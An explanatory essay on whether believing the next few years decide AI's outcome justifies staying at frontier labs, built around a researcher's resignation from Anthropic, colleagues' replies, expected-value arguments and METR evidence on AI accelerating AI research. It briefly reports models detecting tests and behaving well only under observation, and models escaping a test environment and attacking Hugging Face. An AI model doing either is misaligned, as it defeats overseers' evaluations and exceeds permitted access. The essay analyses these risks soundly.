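# The endgame argument: does believing that the next few years decide how AI turns out justify staying at the frontier of AI development?

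## What is the endgame argument, and who makes it?

The endgame argument is that the next few years will decide whether advanced artificial intelligence turns out well or disastrously, so careful people and companies should stay at the front of AI development, where they can influence the result. Many people who build the most advanced systems accept some version of it. Others agree about the next few years but conclude that careful people should slow down or get out. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, brought that disagreement to a very large audience on September 8, 2026, when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X.

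Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, are frontier companies, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached. Anthropic is also a safety-minded company, in the sense that it gives reducing catastrophic risk as a main reason for its existence, whether or not it acts accordingly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes an Anthropic worker's resignation as especially striking because the company has made responsible development central to its identity.

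The danger both sides have in mind comes mostly from a failure of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it. Developers train a model and then test it to find out what it does, because they cannot program the behavior they want directly, as they could in ordinary software. These tests have become harder to trust. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said that models knowing they are under test is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test gives little evidence about how it will behave elsewhere.

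People think time is short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, uses a narrower definition, under which AI improves itself with no human intervention. The difference matters when someone says that a company is "racing" toward recursive self-improvement, because under the broad definition it happens by degrees and has no clear starting date, while under the narrow one a company either has or hasn't achieved it. Under either definition, the worry is that progress could become too fast for people to follow, and that a flaw in one generation of systems could carry over into the next.

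### What Coxon wrote

Coxon's thread opened with the charge that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the thread at length, and the main passages match those in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. (Nolan puts the post on a Monday. Other outlets put it on Tuesday, which is what September 8 was.)

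He saw different problems at the two companies. At OpenAI, he wrote, many staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, people understood the stakes well and were racing anyway because, in his words, "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". That last quote summarizes the endgame argument, which he was quitting over.

Coxon used the word "endgame" a little later. He called it a "hubristic gamble" to accept the race and move into the endgame, and wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office chat program). He added that anyone who tries to "speedrun alignment" should first have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". These are two separate objections. The first is that a private company would have no right to take this bet on everyone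 else's behalf, even if the odds were good. The second is that a desperate gamble makes sense only after the less desperate options have run out, and Coxon doubted that they had.

He thought recent incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. His example was OpenAI's models escaping a test environment and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he wrote that preventing one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

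Some coverage made the accusation broader than it was. PBS reported that Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* is closer to his words, reporting that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. His interviews support this reading. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and was not currently cutting corners. He feared that pressure to race would force a company to start. If he is right, Anthropic's good intentions do not resolve his complaint, which is about what competition does to a company that has them.

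By November he sounded harsher. According to Grayson, he said at Stanford University that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that worried employees do not leave en masse, and that governments would have to coordinate. His claim about the companies' motive is harder to establish than a claim about pressure, and Grayson reports no new evidence for it.

Coxon's testimony draws on three years in pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which a model picks up general abilities from large amounts of data, so his job was to make models more capable. He had not led safety research at either company. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested. Other accounts make the stay shorter. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post (paddo, 2026),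 collects reports that he started in July and that he stayed only six weeks. He kept his equity in OpenAI.

Coxon gave up his unvested shares, and with them his stake in Anthropic's value, which counts against the popular theory that the company's staff talk frighteningly to inflate that value. His OpenAI shares give him an interest in a competitor, though his thread was harder on OpenAI's staff than on Anthropic's. His short tenure is a more serious limitation. Four months is enough to learn how colleagues talk, but much less time than one would want for judging how a company behaves when safety and competition conflict. He did not claim to have seen Anthropic behave badly.

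### The replies from people who stayed

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon said much the same. Unusually, this time colleagues still employed at Anthropic answered in public and largely agreed with him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. In his full reply, published in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

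Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate covering ten years, whereas Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and had given no probability. Nolan compares Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question specified people losing control of AI. Losing control is only one route to such an outcome, so it should not get the higher number, which suggests that people hold these estimates loosely. The endgame argument doesn't depend on 10% being exactly right, but it does require the risk to be large enough that who builds the systems, and how, matters a great deal.

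Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, replied in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Current methods can nudge models toward better behavior, he wrote, but there is "nothing that can robustly align them". Insofar as there is a plan, he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. The plan therefore relies on recursive self-improvement, the same process that creates the danger. It could still work, but only if each generation is trustworthy enough to work on the next and developers can tell whether it is.

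Marks also said that companies carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. Coxon had reported the second reason, but Coxon's sentence about Anthropic doesn't mention the first. Commercial incentives complicate the picture, because a company that continues for the money would have every reason to offer the endgame argument as its explanation. Marks added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and he had signed an open letter that July asking for ways to pace development deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported more than 1,100 signatures from staff of leading AI companies, while Nolan reported more than 1,300. Marks wrote that he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make the worst outcomes less likely.

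Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. The people in this dispute hold similar views of the danger and of how little anyone knows about controlling it. They disagree about what a person or a company should do about it, so better evidence that AI is dangerous would not by itself settle the dispute.

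### Where "crunch time" came from

Coxon told WIRED that colleagues described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". He told The Wall Street Journal that "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common terms inside AI companies, and that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. Crowdfund Insider summarized the Journal interview in *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

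"Crunch time" is the older of the two terms in writing about AI safety, where it was used more narrowly. It meant the short period before AI systems become powerful enough to decide the outcome, and people who used it claimed that effort counts for more then than earlier. For example, *Slowing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what makes time near the end more valuable. Researchers would have stronger models to help with safety work and a better idea of what the critical systems look like. Governments and companies would be more alert to the danger. Companies could also do the extra work of making the critical model safe, known as the "alignment tax", because that model would exist. But the field would be more crowded, so one more person might count for less. *Slowing AI* concludes that crunch time is, roughly speaking, more valuable than the time before it, but that the size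 of the difference is unclear and depends on the goal.

The post is about how to slow AI down, and none of this is advice to join a company. One reader replied that someone should look for a way to make crunch time last longer, which is nearly the opposite of hurrying to be in position for it. But one passage does anticipate the later argument. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. If a leading company uses up its lead by slowing down now, it cannot use it to slow down later, when the pause may be worth more. The author concluded that people who design slowdowns should avoid measures that let everyone else catch up. The same reasoning could easily lead someone to think that a careful company should acquire a lead so that it can slow down later.

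By early 2025, as forecasts of powerful AI moved closer, some writers on AI safety had listed a job at a leading company among the sensible responses to crunch time. They reasoned that outsiders would soon lack access to the strongest models and would struggle to contribute. This adds to the original idea a claim about where people can have influence. A person could accept that the next two years matter more than the following twenty and still spend those two years in government, at a university or organizing protests.

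"Endgame" has stronger connotations. In chess, it is the last phase, when few pieces are left and a single mistake can lose the game. Applied to AI, the word suggests that the position is already set and all that remains is to play it well. Someone who calls the present an endgame has partly accepted that the race cannot be stopped. Coxon disputed that in his thread, but he did not dispute that time was short. At Stanford he told students with technical skills that they had about "a year to add something" at the frontier companies before recursive self-improvement took over, after which everything would be politics.

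### The argument at its strongest

In its strongest form, the argument is that several well-funded companies, in more than one country, are trying to build AI that can do AI research, and none can stop the others by quitting. Whoever succeeds first will choose how to train those systems, how long to test them and who gets to use them, and some of these choices will be very hard to undo once the systems are building their successors. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system. The best way to learn is to work on the strongest models, which frontier companies have before anyone else, and the models themselves will eventually do much of the safety work. A careful company at the frontier can therefore study the danger early and fund the research from its own revenue. Governments will listen to it, and its rivals may feel pressure to copy its safety practices, an effect that Amodei calls a race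 to the top. If it is ahead, it can also use some of its lead to pause at the most dangerous moment without letting someone worse take first place. If it drops out, the dangerous systems will arrive at nearly the same time, and the people in charge of them will be less worried on average. So the greater someone thinks the risk is, the more they should want careful companies at the frontier.

That last step explains how Hubinger could endorse so much of Coxon's thread without resigning. A grim estimate of the risk makes it more valuable to have the right people involved, so it does not count against the argument in the way an outsider would expect. But it also makes it more harmful to bring the danger closer, which a careful company that trains frontier models may well do. Coxon's demand for "extraordinary confidence" is based on this second effect. Which effect is larger depends on how companies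 compete, and that cannot be inferred from the size of the risk.

Competitors also have reasons to overrate the argument's central premise, that others would do worse. Coxon told Axios that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" helped people justify pressing on. This is one man's impression after a few months. But the people judging these rivals compete with them and have a financial stake in the result, so the premise deserves more checking than an ordinary forecast.

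This reasoning is not unique to Anthropic. Marks attributed it to AI developers in general. Nolan reports that executives at both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had expressed the same view in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. In that post he also called the race to self-improving AI risky and favored both voluntary slowing and binding rules, so someone can accept part of the endgame argument and still want the race to slow down.

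### A company's choice and an employee's choice

People use the argument to defend two decisions. The first is a company's decision to keep competing, which means raising money, buying chips, training the next model and selling it. The second is an employee's decision to keep working there. People can defend either by saying "if we don't, someone worse will", but the company's case requires that a worse company would take its place, while the employee's requires that a worse employee would take the job.

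For the company, "someone worse" is a rival firm or a foreign state. A frontier company's presence can change how fast the others move, how much investors put into the field and what governments are willing to demand. Founders have used this version of the argument to justify starting one new AI company after another. For the employee, "someone worse" is whoever would get the job next. One resignation rarely changes when a model appears, so the effect of staying depends on what the person does there and how well a replacement would do it. Coxon, for instance, worked on making models more capable, while Hubinger and Marks work on making them safe, and that difference matters.

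Whether Anthropic should compete at the frontier and whether a particular person should work there are separate questions. Someone might think that Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race and still think that a good safety researcher does more there than anywhere else. Another person might be glad that Anthropic competes but see no reason to work there if a hundred equally able applicants are waiting. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed AI-safety-focused people working at frontier companies as a separate question in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), about his move from the grant-maker to the company.

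Coxon attacked both versions in one thread. His line about a private company's Slack is aimed at the company. His closing appeal is aimed at the employee, since people say "it's happening anyway" when they believe that leaving would change nothing. The replies answer only part of this. Hubinger credited Anthropic with trying its best, but that does not show that it should be racing. Marks explained why companies continue without arguing that they are right to. His reason for staying concerned his own safety research, and a reader could fully accept it while still believing that Anthropic should not train another model.

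## What must be true for the argument to justify staying?

The endgame argument combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others. Anyone who concludes that a careful company should stay at the frontier needs all six of these premises:

1. The next few years will largely settle whether advanced AI turns out well or disastrously.
2. A frontier company can influence the result in ways that others cannot.
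3. The company will use its influence in ways that lower the risk of catastrophe.
4. Taking part adds less risk than it removes.
5. The same people and money could not do more good elsewhere.
6. No moral rule forbids taking part, even when taking part lowers the risk.

An employee can apply the same list to their own job and may get different answers. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, someone in a safety role can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall.

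For the argument to justify staying, the company's influence must do good, which is easy to assume without arguing for it. According to a guide by 80,000 Hours, besides doing safety research and setting an example for rivals, a responsible frontier company could use early, safe systems for defensive work such as information security, warn credibly about dangers in its own models and coordinate with other companies. Being at the cutting edge makes all of this possible or more effective. But the company could also use its influence to protect its revenue. Staying near the front while giving enough priority to reducing risk is, according to the guide, a tightrope that "seems difficult to walk".

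Dario Amodei (2026) gives Anthropic's version of the middle premises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the company's founders thought they could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He admits there is a tension, since a leading company can do more to get its rivals to improve, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei compares a world with Anthropic to one without it. The fifth premise is harder to satisfy, because if the company closed, some of its staff could test models for governments, do safety research at universities or campaign for regulation. Most of the company's money would not fund that work, since investors supplied it in the hope of a return. Anthropic can therefore justify its use of the money more easily than its use of the staff.

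The moral premise differs from the others because no amount of risk reduction can satisfy an absolute prohibition. Some people think it is always wrong to speed up AI while nobody has a plan for making it safe. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posting as So8res (2026), is unsure whether it is acceptable for a company to build something that threatens everyone because it would do so more safely than its competitors. But he argues that a company taking on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances.

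### Why urgency does not settle the direction

The first four premises fit into a simple formula:

*Value of staying = stakes × chance that the window is decisive × (risk removed − risk added)*

The stakes are whatever humanity would lose in a catastrophe. Each of the two risks is a change in the probability of that catastrophe, in percentage points, assuming the next few years are decisive. The formula leaves out anything that staying would achieve if those years did not matter much, such as research that becomes useful decades later.

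Neither the stakes nor the chance can be negative, so only the part in parentheses can make staying harmful. Suppose staying removes 3 points of risk and adds 2. Someone who used to think there was a 20% chance that the window was decisive, and now thinks it is 80%, should value staying four times as much. But if staying adds 4 points instead of 2, they should consider it four times as harmful. A stronger belief that the next few years are decisive therefore makes the choice more important but doesn't favor staying at the frontier.

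Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made much the same point without a formula. *How to make the best of the most important century?* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes two ways to act on the belief that this century is decisive. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing AI too fast, so people should discourage investment, build trust between countries and buy time. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who develops advanced AI first, so people should help the better country or company move faster. The two frames often imply contradictory actions, and Karnofsky wrote that it was often very hard to say whether something like starting a new AI lab made a good outcome more likely. He ended the series with *Call to vigilance* (2021) instead of the usual call to action, because it was unclear which actions would help and which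 would do harm.

He took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition. He wrote that people get more animated about helping good guys beat bad guys than about avoiding a disaster that has no villain, and that they tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favored company is also lucrative and exciting, while urging caution is seldom either. This suggests that people will believe a rival is worse on weaker evidence than they would normally accept, though it doesn't show that any particular rival would be just as careful.

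Greater danger may not make it more important to get through the next few years. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about the risk of extinction tends to weaken the case for reducing it. One reason is that surviving a danger is worth less if more dangers follow. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it would survive four more centuries on average, compared with 99 if the risk were 1%. People who use the word "endgame" usually assume that the danger will fall sharply once the critical period is over. That would answer Thorstad's objection, but they need to argue for it separately. The objection affects how much the choice between staying and leaving matters, not which choice is better.

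### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival is the first to build AI powerful enough to decide the outcome, and 10% if the careful company is. If the company stays, it has a 30% chance of being first. If it leaves, a rival will certainly be first and the risk is 20%. Staying gives

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

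So staying removes 3 percentage points of risk. The company is half as dangerous as its rivals, but that 10-point advantage counts only in the 30% of cases where the company reaches dangerous AI first. The company's participation also adds risk by making dangerous AI arrive sooner. Staying is better than leaving if this acceleration adds less than 3 points of risk, and worse if it adds more.

Now suppose that the company also persuades its rivals to adopt better safety practices, which lowers their risk to 18%. The sum becomes

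0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 18% = 15.6%,

and the break-even rises to 4.4 points. The chance of being first still contributes 3 of these, and the improvement in rivals contributes the other 1.4.

Other assumptions change the margin a great deal. In each row below, the risk without the company is still 20%.

| Invented assumption | Risk if the company stays | Break-even for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| The company is never first but improves rivals to 18% | 18% | 2 points |
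| The company may be first, but competition worsens rivals to 22% | 18.4% | 1.6 points |
| The company may be first, but a rival soon follows with a dangerous system of its own | 19.7% | 0.3 points |

The top row is close to how Amodei describes Anthropic's purpose. He writes that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that it still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If he is right, a company could do some good from second or third place, where it would probably accelerate the field less.

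The middle row covers the possibility that staying could make rivals more dangerous as well as faster, which people can miss when they think only about speed. In *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a critic guesses that Anthropic now speeds up AI "at least a little", though not that much, and that its presence pushes OpenAI to release products with a bit less care.

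The bottom row depends on what happens after the company wins. The original 10% was meant to include the risk from anything rivals built later. If it covers only the company's own system, and a rival's system soon adds another 10% risk, the total risk when the company is first is 10% plus 10% of the remaining 90%, or 19%, and hardly any of the advantage is left. To avoid this, the company would need a long lead, a way to use its AI to protect against the rival's, or enough influence to make the rival wait. Leads now seem to be short. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's to be less than a month.

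A careful company's safety advantage depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, careless companies will manage it too, and if it is close to impossible in the time available, careful companies will fail along with everyone else. The endgame argument therefore works best in between, where care makes the difference between success and failure. But opinions on the difficulty vary widely. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, whose estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

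The two sides have put numbers on few of their disagreements, but one is the chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. The critical post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) recounts a conversation about this between its author and Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic. They agreed that a 15% chance could change one's view of the strategy of staying at the frontier, but Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The post concedes that at 5% it would be unclear how to weigh this danger against catastrophic misuse of AI. No company has a lead of anything like ten years, so if such a pause is necessary, only an agreement or a law could provide it.

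The calculation so far has compared staying with doing nothing. But someone could think that Anthropic makes the world safer and still think its employees should leave, because they could reduce risk more elsewhere. Suppose they could remove 2 points of risk by helping governments test models, for instance. In the basic case, where staying removes 3 points, acceleration would then have to add less than 1 point for staying to be the better choice.

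### How a short window can change the answer

A decisive period can be long, as in Karnofsky's claim about a whole century. The period's length matters separately because it changes how much risk a person can remove or add, and what else they have time to do.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) sets out the main effects of timing. He points out that people find it hard to foresee distant problems, so early work on a specific danger is often misdirected. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. This favors waiting, but several other effects favor starting early. Changing course, building skills and improving organizations all do more good the sooner they happen. Money and movements can grow,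 and Ord thought that an early hour spent recruiting people might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has "serial depth", meaning that each stage must be complete before the next can begin.

These effects are large. Ord found it plausible that specific research done too early would be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. In 2014, when the experts he cited gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by around 2040, he concluded that people should mostly build general resources such as money, influence and supporters first, and do more specialist work as the danger approached.

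If the danger is now close, Ord's reasoning favors direct work by people who are already in a position to do it. A safety researcher at a frontier company has access to the strongest models and knows whom to persuade. If this researcher moved to a government institute and needed a year to become equally useful there, the lost year would hardly matter over a twenty-year career, but it would be half of a two-year window. A company that dropped out would have even more trouble recovering its position, because it would have to raise money, buy chips and rehire staff while its rivals kept advancing.

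The same reasoning weakens the case for newcomers. One reason 80,000 Hours gives for taking a frontier job is that it provides skills and connections, which are especially valuable early in a career because there is more time to use them. Someone who expects the outcome to be settled in two years cannot count on having that time. Already working at the frontier is not an advantage if the work is harmful, because an experienced researcher who makes models more capable can also add risk immediately.

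Extra time also becomes more valuable near the end. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them for that purpose would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He is arguing for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it.

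If Amodei is right, good safety research at a frontier company removes more risk now than it did in 2023. But acceleration also does more damage now, because it takes away the months when researchers could learn the most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that losing a month added 0.25 points of risk in 2023 and adds 1 point now. A company that brought dangerous AI forward by four months would have added 1 point of risk then and would add 4 now. A benefit of 3 points would have justified staying in 2023, but staying now would require a benefit of more than 4. Serial depth makes the damage worse, because a company can't make up for lost months by hiring more people if the research has to happen in order. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others.

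Short timelines can favor staying because slower alternatives may not take effect in time. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A book that takes five years to have an effect, or a law that takes five years to pass and come into force, therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who puts the chance at four in five would expect only 20% of that value to remain.

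That difference can decide what a person should do. Suppose a campaign for legislation would cut the risk by 4 points if it succeeded in time, and staying at a frontier company would cut it by 1 point on balance. The campaign's expected reduction is 3.2 points at Ord's odds and 0.8 at the more urgent odds, so someone with Ord's view should join the campaign and someone with the more urgent view should stay. The more urgent view favors staying here, but only because it lowers the campaign's expected benefit and staying was already beneficial.

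Ord worries that people already working on AI risk may now be betting on transformative AI arriving early rather than just hedging against it. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median date but could not rule out its arrival within nine months. Given that range, he thinks an organization should support a mix of slow and fast projects rather than put everyone where they would be most useful next year. He also thinks that people who take later dates seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders. But he does not recommend waiting for certainty, because by then only the bluntest and least effective responses would be left.

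Some alternatives to staying are fast, and a public warning is one of the fastest. Jacob Coxon's post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Lichtenberg writes that it differed from earlier warnings in its reach and in the political climate in which it appeared. A warning can also make other people's work more effective because, as *Slowing AI* points out, many of the advantages of acting late depend on whether companies and governments realize that it is late.

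Drawing attention to the risk of catastrophe is still far from reducing it. Forlini complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do, which is a little unfair, since the thread had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models. People can also warn the public without resigning, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks did that week while working at Anthropic, although both were replying to someone who had just quit.

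## Will the next few years decide how AI turns out?

Someone who calls the next year or two "crunch time" is claiming that powerful AI will arrive soon, that what happens then will be hard to reverse, and that people acting now can change it. Each of these claims could be true without the others. An asteroid could be close and its impact irreversible even if nobody could deflect it. A new kind of phone can spread across the world in five years and still leave governments plenty of time to regulate it.

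In the formula from the previous section, the chance that the window is decisive is speed multiplied by irreversibility, while influence affects how much risk staying removes. As a hypothetical example, if there is a 70% chance that powerful AI arrives within three years, and a 40% chance that the outcome would then be hard to reverse, the chance that the window is decisive is only 28%. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns speed, so it could raise the 70% to 95% without changing the 40%.

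### The hinge of history

Philosophers have debated a larger version of the question. Near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have much greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Parfit's period is about a hundred times as long as crunch time. If one three-year stretch in the next 300 years will be decisive, and nothing indicates which, the chance that it is the current one is 1%. A higher estimate requires evidence about AI specifically.

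William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that the present probably isn't the most influential time. He wanted to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their resources now or save them for later, so he defined a time's influence as the good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He accepted that the present would be exceptionally influential if humanity were passing through a brief period of high extinction risk, or if some group were about to lock in its values permanently, perhaps by using AI. But he gave two reasons for doubting that it is the most influential time.

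One objection to the claim that we live at the most influential time is that it has a very low prior probability, which is its probability before considering the evidence. Suppose humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species. Only one of those 10,000 centuries can be the most influential, so each starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the world we observe is 1,000 times more likely if this is the most influential century than if it isn't. Bayes' rule then raises the chance from 0.01% to about 9%, so the claim remains improbable even with very strong evidence. The prior probability for a particular three-year period is about 33 times lower than for a century. MacAskill judged that the actual evidence was not strong enough to overcome the low prior.

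This is a serious problem for anyone who says that the next three years matter more than any others in history, but the endgame argument doesn't need that claim. A researcher deciding whether to stay at Anthropic is choosing mostly among options within one career, not between acting in 2027 and leaving money to people in the year 9000. The next few years could matter far more than the 2040s without being the most influential in a million years.

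MacAskill's other reason is that later people will know more. People have become better able to shape the long-term future as they have learned about the world, so we should expect our successors to be better placed than we are. Someone in 1700 who wanted to help people in the year 3000 would have had almost no idea what to do. Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little applies the same idea on a smaller scale. But knowing more in 2030 will help only if something is still undecided then. If everything might be settled by then, MacAskill's argument gives people a reason to keep the decision open, which favors slowing AI down at least as much as hurrying to be in a position to influence the outcome.

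Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022) that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous in important ways and that neither argument succeeds. A definition based on expected good could cause trouble because expected good depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. People in 1700 could expect to achieve little given what they knew, but someone who knows what happened afterward might find a few easy actions in 1700 that would have changed a great deal. The argument that influence grows with knowledge works much better if expected good is based on what people believed at the time than if it is based on hindsight.

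The low prior is also disputable because it treats the present as a random draw from all of history. When MacAskill posted an early version of the argument online in 2019, Toby Ord objected that earlier times should get more weight, because extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once and people who live early get the first chance to cause or prevent it. If these replies work, they remove a reason to be confident that the present is ordinary, but they give no reason to think that 2027 is special.

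Holden Karnofsky tried to give such a reason for the century as a whole in the 2021 series cited in the previous section. He first argued that our time is unusual even without considering AI. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, in about 8,200 years it would be some 10^70 times its present size, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be limited to a short stretch of history. He then argued that AI able to automate scientific research could bring about a radically different future within decades. He estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

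Those numbers are a good reason to think this century matters, but they don't justify singling out a three-year window. A 10% chance spread evenly over 15 years is less than 1% a year. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had no reason in 2021 to treat the late 2020s as the endgame, so the case for doing so has to rest on what has happened since.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member declined a job offer from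 Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of its evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

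The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR judged that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later change look bigger. The team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

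The speed-up matters for recursive self-improvement only to the extent that AI is causing it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speed-up. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told the evaluators that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people were trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to implement.

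Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. The company said that it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive for a company worried about a race, though a company protecting trade secrets would also find it a convenient explanation. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence, but METR controlled its own conclusions and disclosed where the gaps were.

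Among public models, however, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could support the view that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. If he is right, the public will usually learn of an acceleration some months after it starts.

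Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the speed of progress would require a much larger change in how researchers work. She starts from the premise that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. If compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to provide all the extra speed. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To double the total from two units to four, methods would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before.

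Improving methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for testing ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so labor has to increase by the square of the increase in speed. Improving methods two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times the labor. Because easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster, Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, but stresses that it is very uncertain.

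Staff at Anthropic gave a similar estimate, saying the best internal model made their own work about 12 times faster. This agreement is only weak support, because they were answering informal polls with emoji reactions on the office chat program. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

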